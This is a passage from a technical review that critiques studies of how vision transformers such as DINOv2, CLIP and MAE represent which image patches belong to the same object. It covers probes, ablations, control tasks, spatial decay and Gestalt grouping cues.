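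*Objects as Addresses* (2026), a follow-up study that trains no probe, measured how well closeness in the image alone predicts whether two patches belong to the same object. It reports AUC, the chance that a random same-object pair scores higher than a random different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. On COCO photographs, proximity alone reached 0.79 for patches on objects of the same category. The study then matched the pairs so that same-object and different-object pairs had the same category and occurred equally often at every distance and direction, which reduced proximity to chance. On matched pairs, the cosine similarity of the embeddings reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models.

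A trained probe might do better than cosine similarity on matched pairs, so these numbers don't show how Li and colleagues' probe would score on them. But Li and colleagues didn't match their pairs, and class and location probably account for a good part of the 90.2%. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) reuses the probe to study how the signal fades with distance. Because object size, distance and class are correlated in natural images, it controls for size when measuring the effect of distance, and for both size and distance when testing the effect of sharing a class.

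DINOv2's lead over the other models may be partly due to image size. DINOv2 processes the whole image at 518 by 518 pixels. CLIP accepts only 224 by 224, so Li and colleagues enlarged each image to DINOv2's size, cut it into 224-by-224 squares and ran CLIP on each square. This gives both models the same grid of patches, but patches in different squares never exchange information. If the dark deer's head falls in one square and its hindquarters in another, CLIP cannot connect them. Li and colleagues also resized the inputs of MAE and the supervised model to fit DINOv2's grid. The accuracies have no error bars, so the 1.4-point gap between DINOv2-Large and DINOv2-Giant may be due to chance.

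### The reversal between the two versions

Li and colleagues posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in January 2026. According to the first abstract, binding emerges reliably in DINO, MAE and CLIP but is markedly weaker in models trained on ImageNet labels. According to the revised abstract, it emerges reliably in DINO, CLIP and the label-trained models but is weak in MAE. The NeurIPS 2025 proceedings version matches the revision.

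The two results tables explain most of this. Peak depth is the position of the layer with the best accuracy, from 0 for the first layer to 1 for the last.

| Accuracy (%) | Peak depth | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.2 | 0.39 | CLIP | Supervised |
| 82.9 | 0.65 | MAE | CLIP |
| 76.3 | 0.13 | Supervised | MAE |

The numbers are the same in both versions, but the names are on different rows. New experiments would be very unlikely to reproduce three accuracies and three peak depths exactly, so the first version most likely had the wrong labels on these rows, and the revised order is the one to use. The revised paper doesn't explain the change. Li and colleagues' first appendix separately put CLIP at about 85%, which looks closer to the old label, but that experiment used CLIP's own coarser grid, so it can't show which label is right.

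The explanation also changed between versions. In the first, Li and colleagues argued that MAE learns to bind because filling in a hidden patch between two objects requires working out which object it belongs to. They argued that training on labels rewards a model for naming the main object but not for separating individual objects. In the revised version, they say that class labels still provide useful signals about object identity, and they drop the explanation for MAE. Both explanations seem plausible, but at least one of them accounted for a result that was not real. Neither deserves much weight without experiments that vary only the training method.

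One of Li and colleagues' main conclusions is that binding can't come from the transformer architecture alone, because one of the large transformers they tested shows little of it. This conclusion holds despite the swap, since it doesn't depend on which model that is. They don't report results for an untrained network, which would test the point more directly.

The revised results don't support the claim that only self-supervised models have this ability. The paper still has a heading about binding emerging broadly across self-supervised models, but MAE, which learns without labels, now comes last, and the label-trained model does slightly better than CLIP.

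Despite its low score, MAE may hold the grouping information in a form that is hard to read with a probe on its embeddings. *Teaching Matters* found that MAE's attention maps could match human outlines as well as DINO's did. In *Objects as Addresses*, comparing queries and keys in selected heads separated individuals better than the embeddings did in all eight models, including MAE. MAE's strongest heads were in its last layers.

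### Attention and the same-object signal

If a model contains a same-object signal, it might use that signal to make each patch attend to the rest of its object. Li and colleagues tested this by correlating the probe's scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. In two middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the correlations were *r* = 0.163 and *r* = 0.201. Squared, these mean that about 3% and 4% of the variation in attention goes with the probe's scores.

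Li and colleagues report a statistically significant correlation (p < 0.001) and regard its modest size as expected, since attention does many other things. But the result comes from a single artificial test image with two identical red cars and a boat, and one image contains so many pairs of patches that even a tiny correlation will easily pass a significance test. They also did not remove the effect of distance. Neighbouring patches tend to lie on the same object, so a head that attended to nearby patches would produce a positive correlation without using any same-object signal.

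Li and colleagues state in their abstract that the signal "actively guides attention", which is a stronger claim than the correlations support. In the deeper layers, some pairs also received a lot of attention even though the probe assigned the two patches to different objects. Li and colleagues suggest that these pairs may involve background patches that the model reuses for internal computation, like the artefact tokens that Darcet and colleagues found.

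### The ablation

Li and colleagues ran an ablation, which means they changed part of the model's activity and measured the effect. They assumed that each patch embedding is the sum of a feature part, which describes the patch, and a binding part, which carries the information about what the patch belongs with. They used the trained quadratic probe to extract the binding part, then changed it in two ways at layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the probe works best.

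In the first, they shuffled the binding parts among the patches of an image. A patch on the pale deer's head might keep its own features but receive the binding part of a patch of sky. In the second, they used the annotators' outlines to inject the true grouping. They replaced each patch's binding part *b* with

(1 − α) × (average binding part of its object) + α × *b*

so that α = 1 changes nothing and α = 0 gives all the patches of an object exactly the same binding part.

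| Change at layer 18 | Semantic segmentation (%) | Instance segmentation (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| Fully shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Half injected (α = 0.5) | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Fully injected (α = 0) | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

The segmentation scores are average overlaps with human outlines on part of ADE20K, though the same numbers are labeled accuracies in the first version. Li and colleagues trained new linear classifiers for every condition to turn the altered embeddings into masks. The loss covers only the self-distillation part of DINOv2's training, because they left out two other components to simplify the computation. They couldn't measure the loss after injection because DINO's small crops divide the image into different patches, so the object averages no longer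 apply.

Shuffling lowers the instance segmentation score by 6.95 points, about a fifth, and the semantic segmentation score by 4.94 points, about a ninth. The larger drop in instance segmentation is what one would expect if the binding part helped to separate individuals. The model's loss rises by about 9%. All three measures get worse as the shuffling increases, so the results are unlikely to be noise, although Li and colleagues give no error bars here either.

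Shuffling any other part of the embedding might have done the same damage. The layers above layer 18 have never received embeddings that combine the features of a deer with a component from the sky, and they might perform badly on any such mixture. The usual control is to shuffle the embeddings along the same number of randomly chosen directions and compare the damage, but the appendix doesn't describe one. It would also help to choose directions along which the embeddings vary as much as they do along the probe's, because shuffling a component that barely varies has little effect on the embeddings.

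Even if the probe's directions turned out to be special, the reason might be location rather than binding. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so using location helps the probe classify pairs correctly, and its directions may therefore contain information about where each patch is. Shuffling the directions would scramble that information too, and a classifier without it will produce worse masks.

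Injection avoids some of these problems because it adds correct information instead of destroying existing information. The gain of 1.88 points in instance segmentation suggests that the later layers and the classifier can make some use of a cleaner grouping, but the gain is small given that the model received the true outlines. The final layers may blur the injected information, or the classifier may be too simple to use it. Full injection also makes semantic segmentation slightly worse, perhaps because averaging removes useful differences between the parts of an object.

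Li and colleagues present the ablation in their abstract as a sign that binding serves the model's training objective, but in their limitations they disclaim any causal link to downstream performance. Both statements can be true. Shuffling this component caused the scores to get worse, but it has not been shown that they got worse because the model lost track of which patches belong together.

### Control tasks and probe capacity

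Researchers who study language models have faced the same difficulties with probes for longer. A probe is itself trained, so its high accuracy may partly reflect what it learned in training rather than what the model represents. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Its probes used the activations of ELMo, a language model, to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. The control task instead gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random. "Deer" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence, for example. The language model's activations should not encode these random tags, so a probe can only learn them by memorising the tag for each word.

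They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% on parts of speech but also 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity means that one can't tell whether a probe has read off relevant structure or exploited something else.

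Hewitt and Liang also tested a bilinear probe, which has the same *x*ᵀ*My* form as Li and colleagues' full quadratic probe, on finding which other word in a sentence each word depends on grammatically. It scored 89.0% on this task and 82.4% on the matching control, a selectivity of 6.6, so a probe with a simple formula can have considerable capacity. DINOv2-Large embeddings have 1,024 entries, so the linear and diagonal probes have 1,024 weights each, while a symmetric full table has 524,800. However, Li and colleagues constrain the full probe with a penalty on large weights, which in effect pushes it towards fewer directions.

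The control task doesn't carry over directly to images. Unlike a word such as "deer", the same patch of a photograph almost never recurs, so the probe has little to memorise. If researchers also test the probe on new images, as in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, memorised patches wouldn't help it.

The greater danger with patches is that the probe, rather than the model, computes the relation. If a model has a separate direction for each class, the full quadratic probe could learn any table of which classes go together, even a nonsensical one in which deer patches belong with sky but not with other deer. Such a table is of no use to the model, so a probe that learned it easily would have constructed it from class information. A probe trained on real labels could similarly learn that two sky patches almost always share a region while two chair patches often don't. It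 would then classify many pairs correctly without any information about individual chairs.

Li and colleagues report no control task of this kind, but their trained probe did beat three fixed measures: cosine similarity, the plain product of the embeddings, and the product of queries and keys from the next layer. Training the probe therefore helps, but this comparison can't show whether the probe found an existing signal or assembled one from other features.

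*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure of probes. It tested a method that gets answers from a language model through a prompt, and the method scored 74.48% on a random-tag control. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to an assumption behind control tasks that success on random labels depends only on the probe. The representation can also make random labels easier or harder to learn.

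In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because the identity of each word is easier to read from the first. In the vision models too, a layer where the probe scores higher may contain more information about objects, or it may just make class and location easier to combine.

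Li and colleagues' probe is still informative because it sees only two embeddings at a time and nothing of what lies between them. A powerful enough probe given the whole image could work out the objects itself, even from raw pixels. When theirs correctly matches the dark deer's head with its hindquarters and keeps both apart from the pale deer, the model must have supplied the information it used, whether that was the grouping itself or a mixture of location and appearance. To narrow this down, *I Walk the Line* (2026) trained probes on objects of identical shape, colour and texture. Accuracy was regularly higher on the intact objects than on scrambled versions of the same images, so the probes were picking up more than similarity and closeness.

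### Labels as a definition of "object"

Every probe in these experiments also learned what counts as an object from human labels. ADE20K has outlines for whole objects and linked outlines for many of their parts. Li and colleagues trained on whole objects, so their probe learned to use whatever information in the embeddings best predicted those outlines. If they had trained it on parts, it might have learned to separate the pale deer's antlers from its head. Probes could succeed at both tasks, because one embedding can contain information about several ways of dividing up a picture. The 90.2% therefore can't show that DINOv2 favours whole objects over parts, or that it favours any division at all.

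*Objects as Addresses* doesn't train a probe, because each attention head already has its own learned way of comparing patches. On matched pairs, the best comparisons based on queries and keys reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.81 across the eight models. Since no probe was trained, a probe can't have created the relation. The study still needed labels, because it used outlines to choose the heads and layers and then to score them on other images.

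## Object, class, neighbourhood or part

Patches on one deer usually have three things in common: they belong to the same animal, they have the same class and they lie close together. A probe that gives such pairs a high same-object score could be responding to any of these, or to a mixture. A model might also divide the animal into parts, in which case the score would be high within the head and drop between the head and the flank. For the photograph of the two overlapping deer, the four readings predict these scores:

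| Two patches | Individual | Class | Neighbourhood | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side on the pale deer's flank | high | high | high | high |
| Dark deer's head and dark deer's hindquarters | high | high | low | low |
| Pale deer's back and the dark flank just behind it | low | high | high | low |
| Pale deer's antler and the top of its head | high | high | high | low |
| Pale deer's leg and the grass beside it | low | low | high | low |

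Many pairs of patches in a photograph are like the top row, or combine a patch of one thing with a distant patch of something different. All four readings give the same answer for these pairs, so a high average accuracy can't show which reading is correct.

### Individual or class

To separate individuals from classes, Li and colleagues composed a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. They ran their trained probe on it at successive layers of DINOv2-Large. In early layers, a patch on a car scored high with anything that had a similar surface, including the boat's hull. Towards the middle of the network, it scored high only with other patches on the same car. In later layers, it scored high with patches on all the red cars.

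In a simpler picture of two identical cars and a boat, whether DINOv2 treated the cars as two objects depended on the layer. Before layer 12 of 24, pairs with one patch on each car correctly scored close to 0. These scores then rose, and many were close to 1 by the final layer. Pairs with both patches on the same car started at about 0.5 and moved towards 1, though some stayed near 0 even in deep layers.

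A vision transformer can tell identical cars apart only by their location. Li and colleagues prove that two patches with the same content would get the same embedding without position information. They also trained linear probes to recover each patch's coordinates, and the probes' error rose markedly at layer 21. They suggest that the network uses location to tell objects apart and discards it once it is no longer needed. The timing supports this only loosely, because the network begins to merge the two cars well before layer 21.

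Location may also explain another result from Li and colleagues. They took four identical cars, each divided by the patch grid in the same way, and subtracted the embeddings of one car's patches from those of the matching patches on the other three. The differences formed three distinct clusters, one for each of the other cars, which they interpret as representations of individual objects. But every patch on the second car lies at the same offset from its match on the first, so embeddings that encoded only coordinates could produce the same three clusters.

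The merging in late layers might come from the probe. When *Objects as Addresses* reconstructed Li and colleagues' training pairs, only 1.0% paired patches from two different objects of the same category. A probe that treated all the cars in each photograph as one object would therefore lose at most about one percentage point of accuracy. On pairs chosen the same way from another dataset, Pascal VOC, knowing only whether two patches had the same category gave an AUC of 0.948. If class is easy to read from late layers, training on such pairs would do little to make a probe distinguish objects of the same class.

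The test is harder when both patches come from the same category. Geusen and Konukoglu (2026), in *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA*, trained quadratic probes on ADE20K and scored them only on such pairs, for example on whether two horse patches belonged to the same horse. DINOv3 reached an AUC of 0.871 and DINOv2 0.833. An MAE model they trained themselves matched DINOv2 at 0.836, although MAE came last in Li and colleagues' comparison, so part of DINOv2's lead in that comparison may have come from class information. However, Geusen and Konukoglu did not match the distances between patches, and proximity alone gave 0.79 on same-category pairs in COCO. The datasets differ, but the probes seem to have gained little beyond what proximity provides.

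Some of the best evidence that late layers still separate individuals comes from *Objects as Addresses*, which pasted two pixel-identical copies of a zebra onto a natural background and examined an attention head in layer 10 of a 12-layer DINOv2. The paper defines a patch's attention address as the average position of the patches it attends to. Each copy had its own address in all nine combinations of three zebras and three backgrounds. Moving one copy shifted its address by 4.68 patches on average and the other copy's by only 0.98.

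A head computes its queries and keys from the patch embeddings, so the embeddings at that depth must still contain the information that distinguishes the two zebras, though not prominently. The same study clustered the patches of 1,587 COCO photographs that contained several objects of one category, then compared the clusters with the individual objects annotators had marked, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clusters based on DINOv2's final embeddings scored 0.289, lower than the 0.325 for clusters based only on the patches' coordinates, which carry no information about what the picture showed. Clusters based on the selected head's attention patterns scored 0.649.

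### How far the signal reaches

If the probe mainly responds to proximity, its scores should fall as two patches of the same object get further apart. Mayank Singal tested this in the preprint *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*. He trained probes on DINOv2-Large and DINOv3-Large with equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. Using only same-object pairs from other images, he then measured how the probability of the answer "same" changed with distance on the patch grid. Distant pairs come more often from large objects, so he compared objects of similar size.

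In an early layer of DINOv3, the probability for objects of 8 to 16 patches fell from 0.74 for pairs less than 3 patches apart to 0.59 for pairs 10 to 15 apart. For objects of more than 64 patches it fell from 0.74 to 0.54. The curves for different sizes nearly coincide, so distance matters much more than size. Singal describes the fall with the formula

P(*d*) = *a* · exp(−*d*/λ) + *c*

where *d* is the distance in patches. The first term is the local part of the signal, which shrinks to about 37% of its value with every λ patches. The constant *c* is a floor that remains however far apart the patches are.

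On COCO, Singal found λ ≈ 5.5 and *c* ≈ 0.43, and the nearest pairs had a probability of 0.69. He gives no value for *a*, but if those nearest pairs were 1.5 patches apart on average, then

*a* = (0.69 − 0.43) ÷ exp(−1.5/5.5) ≈ 0.34

With these values, the formula gives 0.57 at 5 patches, 0.49 at 10 and 0.44 at 20. Most of the fall happens within the first ten patches.

In DINOv3, the decay appeared with all three types of probe that Singal tried, but the drop from near pairs to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. CLIP gave a similar curve, with λ ≈ 7.6 and *c* ≈ 0.42. MAE showed no decay because the probe hardly worked on it, with an AUC of 0.54. That check used one layer and one probe per model, and Geusen and Konukoglu's result for MAE suggests that a different layer or probe might have found a signal.

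Singal grants that some decay is expected, since neighbouring patches tend to have similar embeddings. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) even uses the rate at which similarity falls with distance to measure how much spatial structure an encoder preserves. Decay also has a statistical cause, because distant patches are less often on the same object. When the embeddings show that two patches are far apart but leave it unclear whether they share an object, a probe is more accurate if it gives them a lower score. Some decay would therefore appear even in a model that represented whole objects, if it did so imperfectly.

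### What the floor means

Singal argues that proximity isn't the whole explanation, partly because the floor is far above chance at some layers, which he takes to mean that distant patches of one object remain linked. But chance here is about 0.5, not 0, because half the training pairs were same-object pairs and a probe with no information would settle near that value. The COCO floor of 0.43 is slightly below chance.

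An average of 0.44 for same-object pairs 20 patches apart would be a substantial long-range link if different-object pairs at that distance averaged 0.10, but almost no link if they averaged 0.40. Singal doesn't report the curve for different-object pairs. A probe that responded only to distance could produce the same floor. If 43% of the long-range training pairs were same-object pairs, its best score for every long-range pair would be 0.43, whether or not the two patches belonged together.

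*Objects as Addresses* compares pairs at equal distances. In DINOv2, attention addresses separated same-object from different-object pairs with an AUC of 0.870 on VOC photographs, while addresses from an artificial head that attended only to nearby patches reached 0.518. The network must therefore encode more than proximity. However, this result comes from a head chosen for separating individuals, so it provides little evidence about what Singal's probe reads from the embeddings.

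### Large objects, walls and sky

Singal also reports that accuracy on same-object pairs falls from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. He thinks large objects extend beyond the range of the signal, so the representation fails to group all their patches together. Because these figures cover only same-object pairs, they don't measure how well the probe tells objects apart. A probe that always answered "same" would score 100% at every size.

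Many of the largest "objects" may be walls, floors or stretches of sky, which are not objects in the everyday sense. *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset* (2016) counts 2,693 "object and stuff classes" in the annotations, which cover the whole of each image. These regions can therefore have their own outlines, and they tend to be among the largest in a photograph. Singal describes no step that removes them. If they are in the data, part of the drop to 61.6% comes from pairs such as two distant patches of sky, where it is hard to say what it would mean to group an individual correctly.

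Walls, floors and sky can't account for the decay with distance, because it also appears on COCO, whose instance outlines cover countable things such as people and cars. But Singal reports accuracy by size only for ADE20K. Repeating that measurement without walls, floors and sky would show how much of the weakness concerns large things such as buses and horses.

### The same-class gap

Singal found that the probe correctly separated two objects of the same class less often than two objects of different classes. The gap was 13.5 percentage points in DINOv2 and 12.5 in DINOv3, measured at the layer where each model's gap was largest. It was still 12.6 points after matching the pairs on distance and 13.1 after matching them on object size, so neither factor explains the gap. On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches.

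A simpler classifier based on the cosine similarity of the embeddings had gaps of only 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3. Singal concludes that the probe detects a binding relation that cosine similarity misses. But a larger gap means that a classifier makes more of one kind of mistake relative to its other answers, and the trained probe has the larger gap. The probe probably learned to use class, which helps in training whenever most pairs of different objects also differ in class.

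The accuracy gap between different-class and same-class pairs is evidence against a purely neighbourhood-based explanation, since it remains when pairs are matched on distance. It doesn't show that the signal follows class rather than individuals, as Singal suggests for the part of the signal that remains at long range. A probe that correctly separated 90% of different-class pairs and 77% of same-class pairs would have a 13-point gap and still tell most individuals of the same class apart. Both rates are needed to determine which kind of information dominates.

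Class need not have this effect on every measure. In *Objects as Addresses*, the attention addresses in DINOv2 separated patches on two objects of the same category, such as two dogs (AUC 0.867), at least as well as patches on objects of different categories, such as a dog and a chair (AUC 0.850).

The results also conflict on layer depth. In Li and colleagues' red-car picture, individuals are clearest in the middle layers of DINOv2 and merge towards the final layers. Singal's same-class gap in the same model is largest in the middle, at 13.5 points, and smallest in the final layer, at 4.0. The results may be compatible, because photographs rarely contain identical objects and the two probes had different mixtures of training pairs. But a few composed pictures of cars are not enough to establish a general rule that middle layers represent individuals and late layers represent classes.

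### Parts and hidden regions

Singal used ADE20K's part outlines to pair a patch on one part of an object, such as a mug's handle, with a patch elsewhere on the same object. The probe grouped these pairs as often as two patches within the whole object, and far more often than patches on unrelated objects. This is evidence that the probe does not group patches by part. It is weak evidence about the model, because the probe was trained on outlines of whole objects, and because the handle is close to the rest of the mug, so proximity could have produced the same result.

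People make a better test because a head and a torso look very different. *Objects as Addresses* used 215 COCO scenes with several people and compared pairs of parts from the same person, such as a head and a torso, with pairs from different people, such as one person's head and another's torso, at the same distance and in the same direction. Class can't distinguish the two kinds of pair because everyone is a person, and appearance helps less because both kinds join the same two body parts. The similarity of DINOv2's embeddings distinguished them with an AUC of 0.651, compared with 0.935 for the attention addresses. This suggests that the selected attention head groups the parts of one person and keeps different people apart, though the test covered only people.

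Occlusion can split the visible part of an object in two, as with the dark deer, but many occluded objects stay in one piece, like a mug with its base behind a plate. Singal first found that the probe did 8 to 10 points better on occluded objects than on others. After he matched objects by size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2. He attributes the original gap to occluded objects in ADE20K, which tend to be larger and more central. That is puzzling, because the probe did worse on larger objects, so their size should have lowered the score. The matched comparison may still be sound, but it doesn't isolate objects that are split in two.

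Singal acknowledges several other limits. The part and occlusion tests cover only ADE20K and the two DINO models, and the comparison across layers samples four layers in each model. The formula fits poorly at some intermediate layers, and λ changes with the probe and with how the distances are grouped. Singal measures distance in a straight line across the picture, which understates how far apart two points are along a curved object such as a hose. Singal doesn't claim to know what causes the decay and proposes disturbing the model's position information as a next step.

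### A train, twins and a mug

Suppose a long train crosses a picture from edge to edge on a grid 37 patches wide. If the COCO formula held there, neighbouring patches on the train would score about 0.71 and its two ends 0.43. A signal for the whole train would have to score the two ends higher than an equally distant pair with one patch on this train and the other on a train on the next track, though not necessarily as high as neighbours.

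A purely local signal could still help recover the train if it dropped sharply at object edges. A procedure could follow strong links from carriage to carriage, much as Spelke's cohesion principle lets any connected path of surface points join two ends. The procedure would then be doing part of the grouping, and it would fail on the dark deer because no visible path joins the head to the hindquarters.

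The opposite problem arises when separate objects look alike, as with identical twins in matching coats standing shoulder to shoulder. Two patches on either side of the line where the coats meet look alike, have the same class and lie next to each other. A score for whether two patches belong to the same object would have to be low across that line but high between one twin's face and shoes. Any procedure that groups patches by following links would merge the twins after a single wrong link across the coats. *I Walk the Line* tested probes on pairs of identical blobs, and they scored far above the 50.1% baseline even after scrambling had broken up the outlines. Much of their success therefore didn't depend on an intact boundary, which is what would matter most for the twins. *Objects as Addresses* shows a few touching or overlapping animals that one DINOv2 head keeps apart, but says the head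 may not separate every such pair.

For a mug, a same-object signal would have to link the handle to the far side of the cup, but not to an identical mug beside it or to the fingers around the handle, even though the fingers are closer. Some segmentation models can return one mask for the handle and another for the whole mug, but a single same-object score has to treat the handle either as its own object or as part of the mug.

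A convincing test would apply the same probe at the same layer to the train, the twins and the mug. Grouping by class would correctly join the two ends of the train but would also wrongly join the twins. If parts were grouped by proximity instead, the mug's handle would be wrongly joined to the fingers as well as to the mug.

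## The visual cues behind grouping and the components that carry them

To treat the twins in matching coats as separate objects, a model would have to use a cue other than colour, class or closeness, such as the outline of each figure. Psychologists have studied such cues for a century. Researchers test which cues affect a model's grouping by making artificial images in which they vary one cue and hold the others fixed.

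These experiments support claims of different strength. If changing a cue changes a probe's output, information related to the cue has reached the embeddings. If an attention head attends differently when the cue is present, the network responds to the cue at that point. To find out whether the model's grouping depends on that head, researchers have to remove or weaken it and rule out general damage to the model.

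### Cues for grouping and cues for figure and ground

Some cues make people more likely to see elements as belonging together:

- Similarity: the elements share a colour, texture or shape, like the patches of the dark deer's coat.
- Proximity: the elements lie close to one another.
- Continuity: the elements line up along a smooth line or curve, like the two visible stretches of the dark deer's back.
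- Closure: the elements can join into a complete outline despite gaps, like three corners that suggest a triangle.

Other cues make people more likely to see a region as figure and its neighbour as ground:

- Surroundedness: the other region encloses it on all sides.
- Convexity: its outline bulges outwards, not inwards.
- Symmetry: its two sides mirror each other.
- Parallelism: its two edges stay the same distance apart, like the edges of a ribbon.

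Each cue can mislead. For example, the space inside a mug's handle is surrounded by the mug but belongs to the background. The cues also tend to occur together in photographs. A deer in a meadow has a fairly uniform coat, a continuous outline and grass all around it, so a model that groups the deer correctly might be using any of these cues.

### Earlier tests with dots, triangles and illusory shapes

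Kim, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure*, tested closure in Inception, a convolutional network trained to classify photographs. They used complete triangles (*c*), sets of three corners aligned as in a triangle (*a*), and sets of three corners turned out of alignment (*d*). Their measure of closure was

C = s(f(*a*), f(*c*)) − s(f(*d*), f(*c*))

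where f gives the network's embedding of a whole image and s is cosine similarity. If the aligned corners had a similarity of 0.8 to the complete triangle and the disordered corners 0.6, C would be 0.2. Kim and colleagues always rotated the complete triangle relative to the fragments, so that shared pixels couldn't produce the effect. They also gave all three images the same background, because networks tend to respond more strongly to brighter images.

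The closure measure C increased as the visible parts grew from 5% to 50% of each side, much as people perceive closure more strongly when the gaps are smaller. C was zero for the same architecture trained on white noise. It was small but positive for an untrained copy and for a copy trained on photographs with shuffled labels. Most of the effect therefore came from training on correctly labeled photographs, and some came from the convolutional design.

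An earlier experiment by Nicholas Baker and colleagues suggested the opposite. They retrained the last step of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, to tell fat rectangles from thin ones, and it succeeded even when only fragments suggested the rectangle. But when they added noise to find which pixels affected the answer, they found no influence from pixels along the missing edges, whereas the same method does pick out those edges in people. Kim and colleagues reasonably reply that this method identifies influential pixels, not internal representations. Their own measure compares whole images, so it shows that the network represents aligned corners as similar to a triangle, but not that it would link those corners in a picture that also contained other shapes.

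Biscione and Bowers (2022), in *Mixed Evidence for Gestalt Grouping in Deep Neural Networks*, adapted a test from human psychology. Suppose two images each contain one dot, in different places. Adding a second dot at the same place in both does not by itself help tell the images apart, but it may form a close pair in one and a distant pair in the other. People then find the images easier to distinguish. Biscione and Bowers checked whether the extra dots also increased the distance between a network's activations for the two images. They tested 16 networks on proximity, the orientation of a pair, and whether three dots formed a line.

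At the output layer, most convolutional networks trained on labels behaved like people for proximity and lines, and half did for orientation. Vision transformers trained on labels responded consistently only to proximity. In the DINO models, the extra dots instead made the images harder to distinguish. This reversed effect appeared in the middle layers of nearly every network. More complex figures gave even weaker results. Of five sets of these figures that strongly help people, only three consistently helped the convolutional networks.

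Biscione and Bowers concluded that the networks' perceptual properties differ fundamentally from those of people, who are widely thought to group elements before recognizing objects. But the results depend a good deal on the method. When they measured cosine similarity instead of distance, the effects shrank and some reversed. The transformers' results also changed with the background, and plain black or white produced more reversals than random pixels. A network could also represent which dots belong together without making the two images more different overall.

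In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) instead looked at how an MAE model's activations varied within an image. (They are not the group that developed the same-object probe.) They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most. One image was the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with missing wedges lead people to see a white triangle that isn't drawn. In some attention heads, activations inside the illusory triangle differed from those outside it, and the difference disappeared when they turned the discs out of alignment. Along a dotted curve, activations were similar on the dots and in the gaps between them.

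Li, Wen and colleagues also found that the main direction of variation separated annotated objects from background across 1,495 PASCAL VOC photographs, both in the transformer and in a convolutional network trained with MAE's method. This is better evidence than their illusion results, which they showed mostly as single images from selected heads. In a separate test of sensitivity to overall image layout, models trained with MAE or CLIP did better than models trained on labels, and further training on classification lowered the scores. They describe the link between this sensitivity and Gestalt-like grouping as correlational.

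### Figure and ground after the textures change

A probe that separates a deer from a meadow may be responding to fur and grass rather than the deer's shape. To test this, *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* trained linear probes on photographs to label each patch as figure or ground, one probe for every layer of 25 models. For each model, it kept the layer that worked best on other photographs. It then applied these probes, without further training, to images in which random textures or plain colours replaced the contents of each region.

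Some versions swapped the two fillings, so the texture first used for the figure now filled the ground. A probe that always labelled striped or dark areas as figure would be right on one version and wrong on the other. Other versions divided the figure into two differently filled halves, so the probe couldn't succeed just by looking for a single uniform region.

The study then used artificial shapes to test four cues separately. For surroundedness, a random shape lay entirely within the background. For convexity, a curved line divided the image into a bulging region and a hollow one. For parallelism, a winding stripe of constant width crossed the image, and for symmetry, the image consisted of four columns, some with mirror-image edges. In each case, the "correct" figure was the region that had the cue. The medians in this table come from the published scores of the 25 models:

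| Test images | Lowest model (%) | Median (%) | Highest model (%) | Best simple rule (%) | Probes trained on the test type (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8 | 97.4 | 98.2 | 92.4 | – |
| Retextured photographs | 85.8 | 95.4 | 98.6 | 94.4 | 96.4–99.7 |
| Surroundedness | 78.7 | 95.0 | 98.6 | 72.1 | 96.7–99.9 |
| Convexity | 55.5 | 63.2 | 73.0 | 55.0 | 87.9–97.7 |
| Parallelism | 49.8 | 53.5 | 65.2 | 62.7 | 78.4–91.8 |
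| Symmetry | 50.1 | 51.1 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 60.7–81.8 |

The simple rules help rule out simpler explanations. One is to guess from location alone. The others use the true outlines of the regions and choose the figure by its area, its overlap with the image's centre, or the distance between its centre and the image's. These outline-based rules represent a model that divides the picture by texture and then applies a rule of thumb.

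On the retextured photographs, choosing by area gives 94.4%, and nine of the 25 models score below that, so the paper's statement that the models clearly outperform such rules is too broad. The area rule has the advantage of receiving perfect outlines. Even so, the results on these photographs mainly show that most probes don't depend on familiar textures, and they leave open whether the models use shape rather than size.

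The surroundedness images deal with this problem. The shapes were small or large with equal probability, and the small ones never covered the centre of the image, so rules based on size and position did badly. Every model beat all of these rules, and half of the models scored 95% or more. This is strong evidence that the probes pick up something like surroundedness, because the shapes weren't recognisable objects and their fillings were random.

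The paper also describes a strong influence of convexity, but the numbers are much less impressive. The median score was 63.2%, and guessing would give about 50%, so the typical probe followed the convex side only somewhat more often than the hollow one. The effect does seem real, since every model scored above every simple rule, though the smallest margin was only half a point. For parallelism, only DINOv2-Large and BEiT-3-Large beat the area rule. Some models followed the stripes more closely in later layers than in the layer chosen on photographs, which is a reason not to dismiss parallelism altogether. Symmetry had no clear effect, although its role in human figure-ground perception is also disputed.

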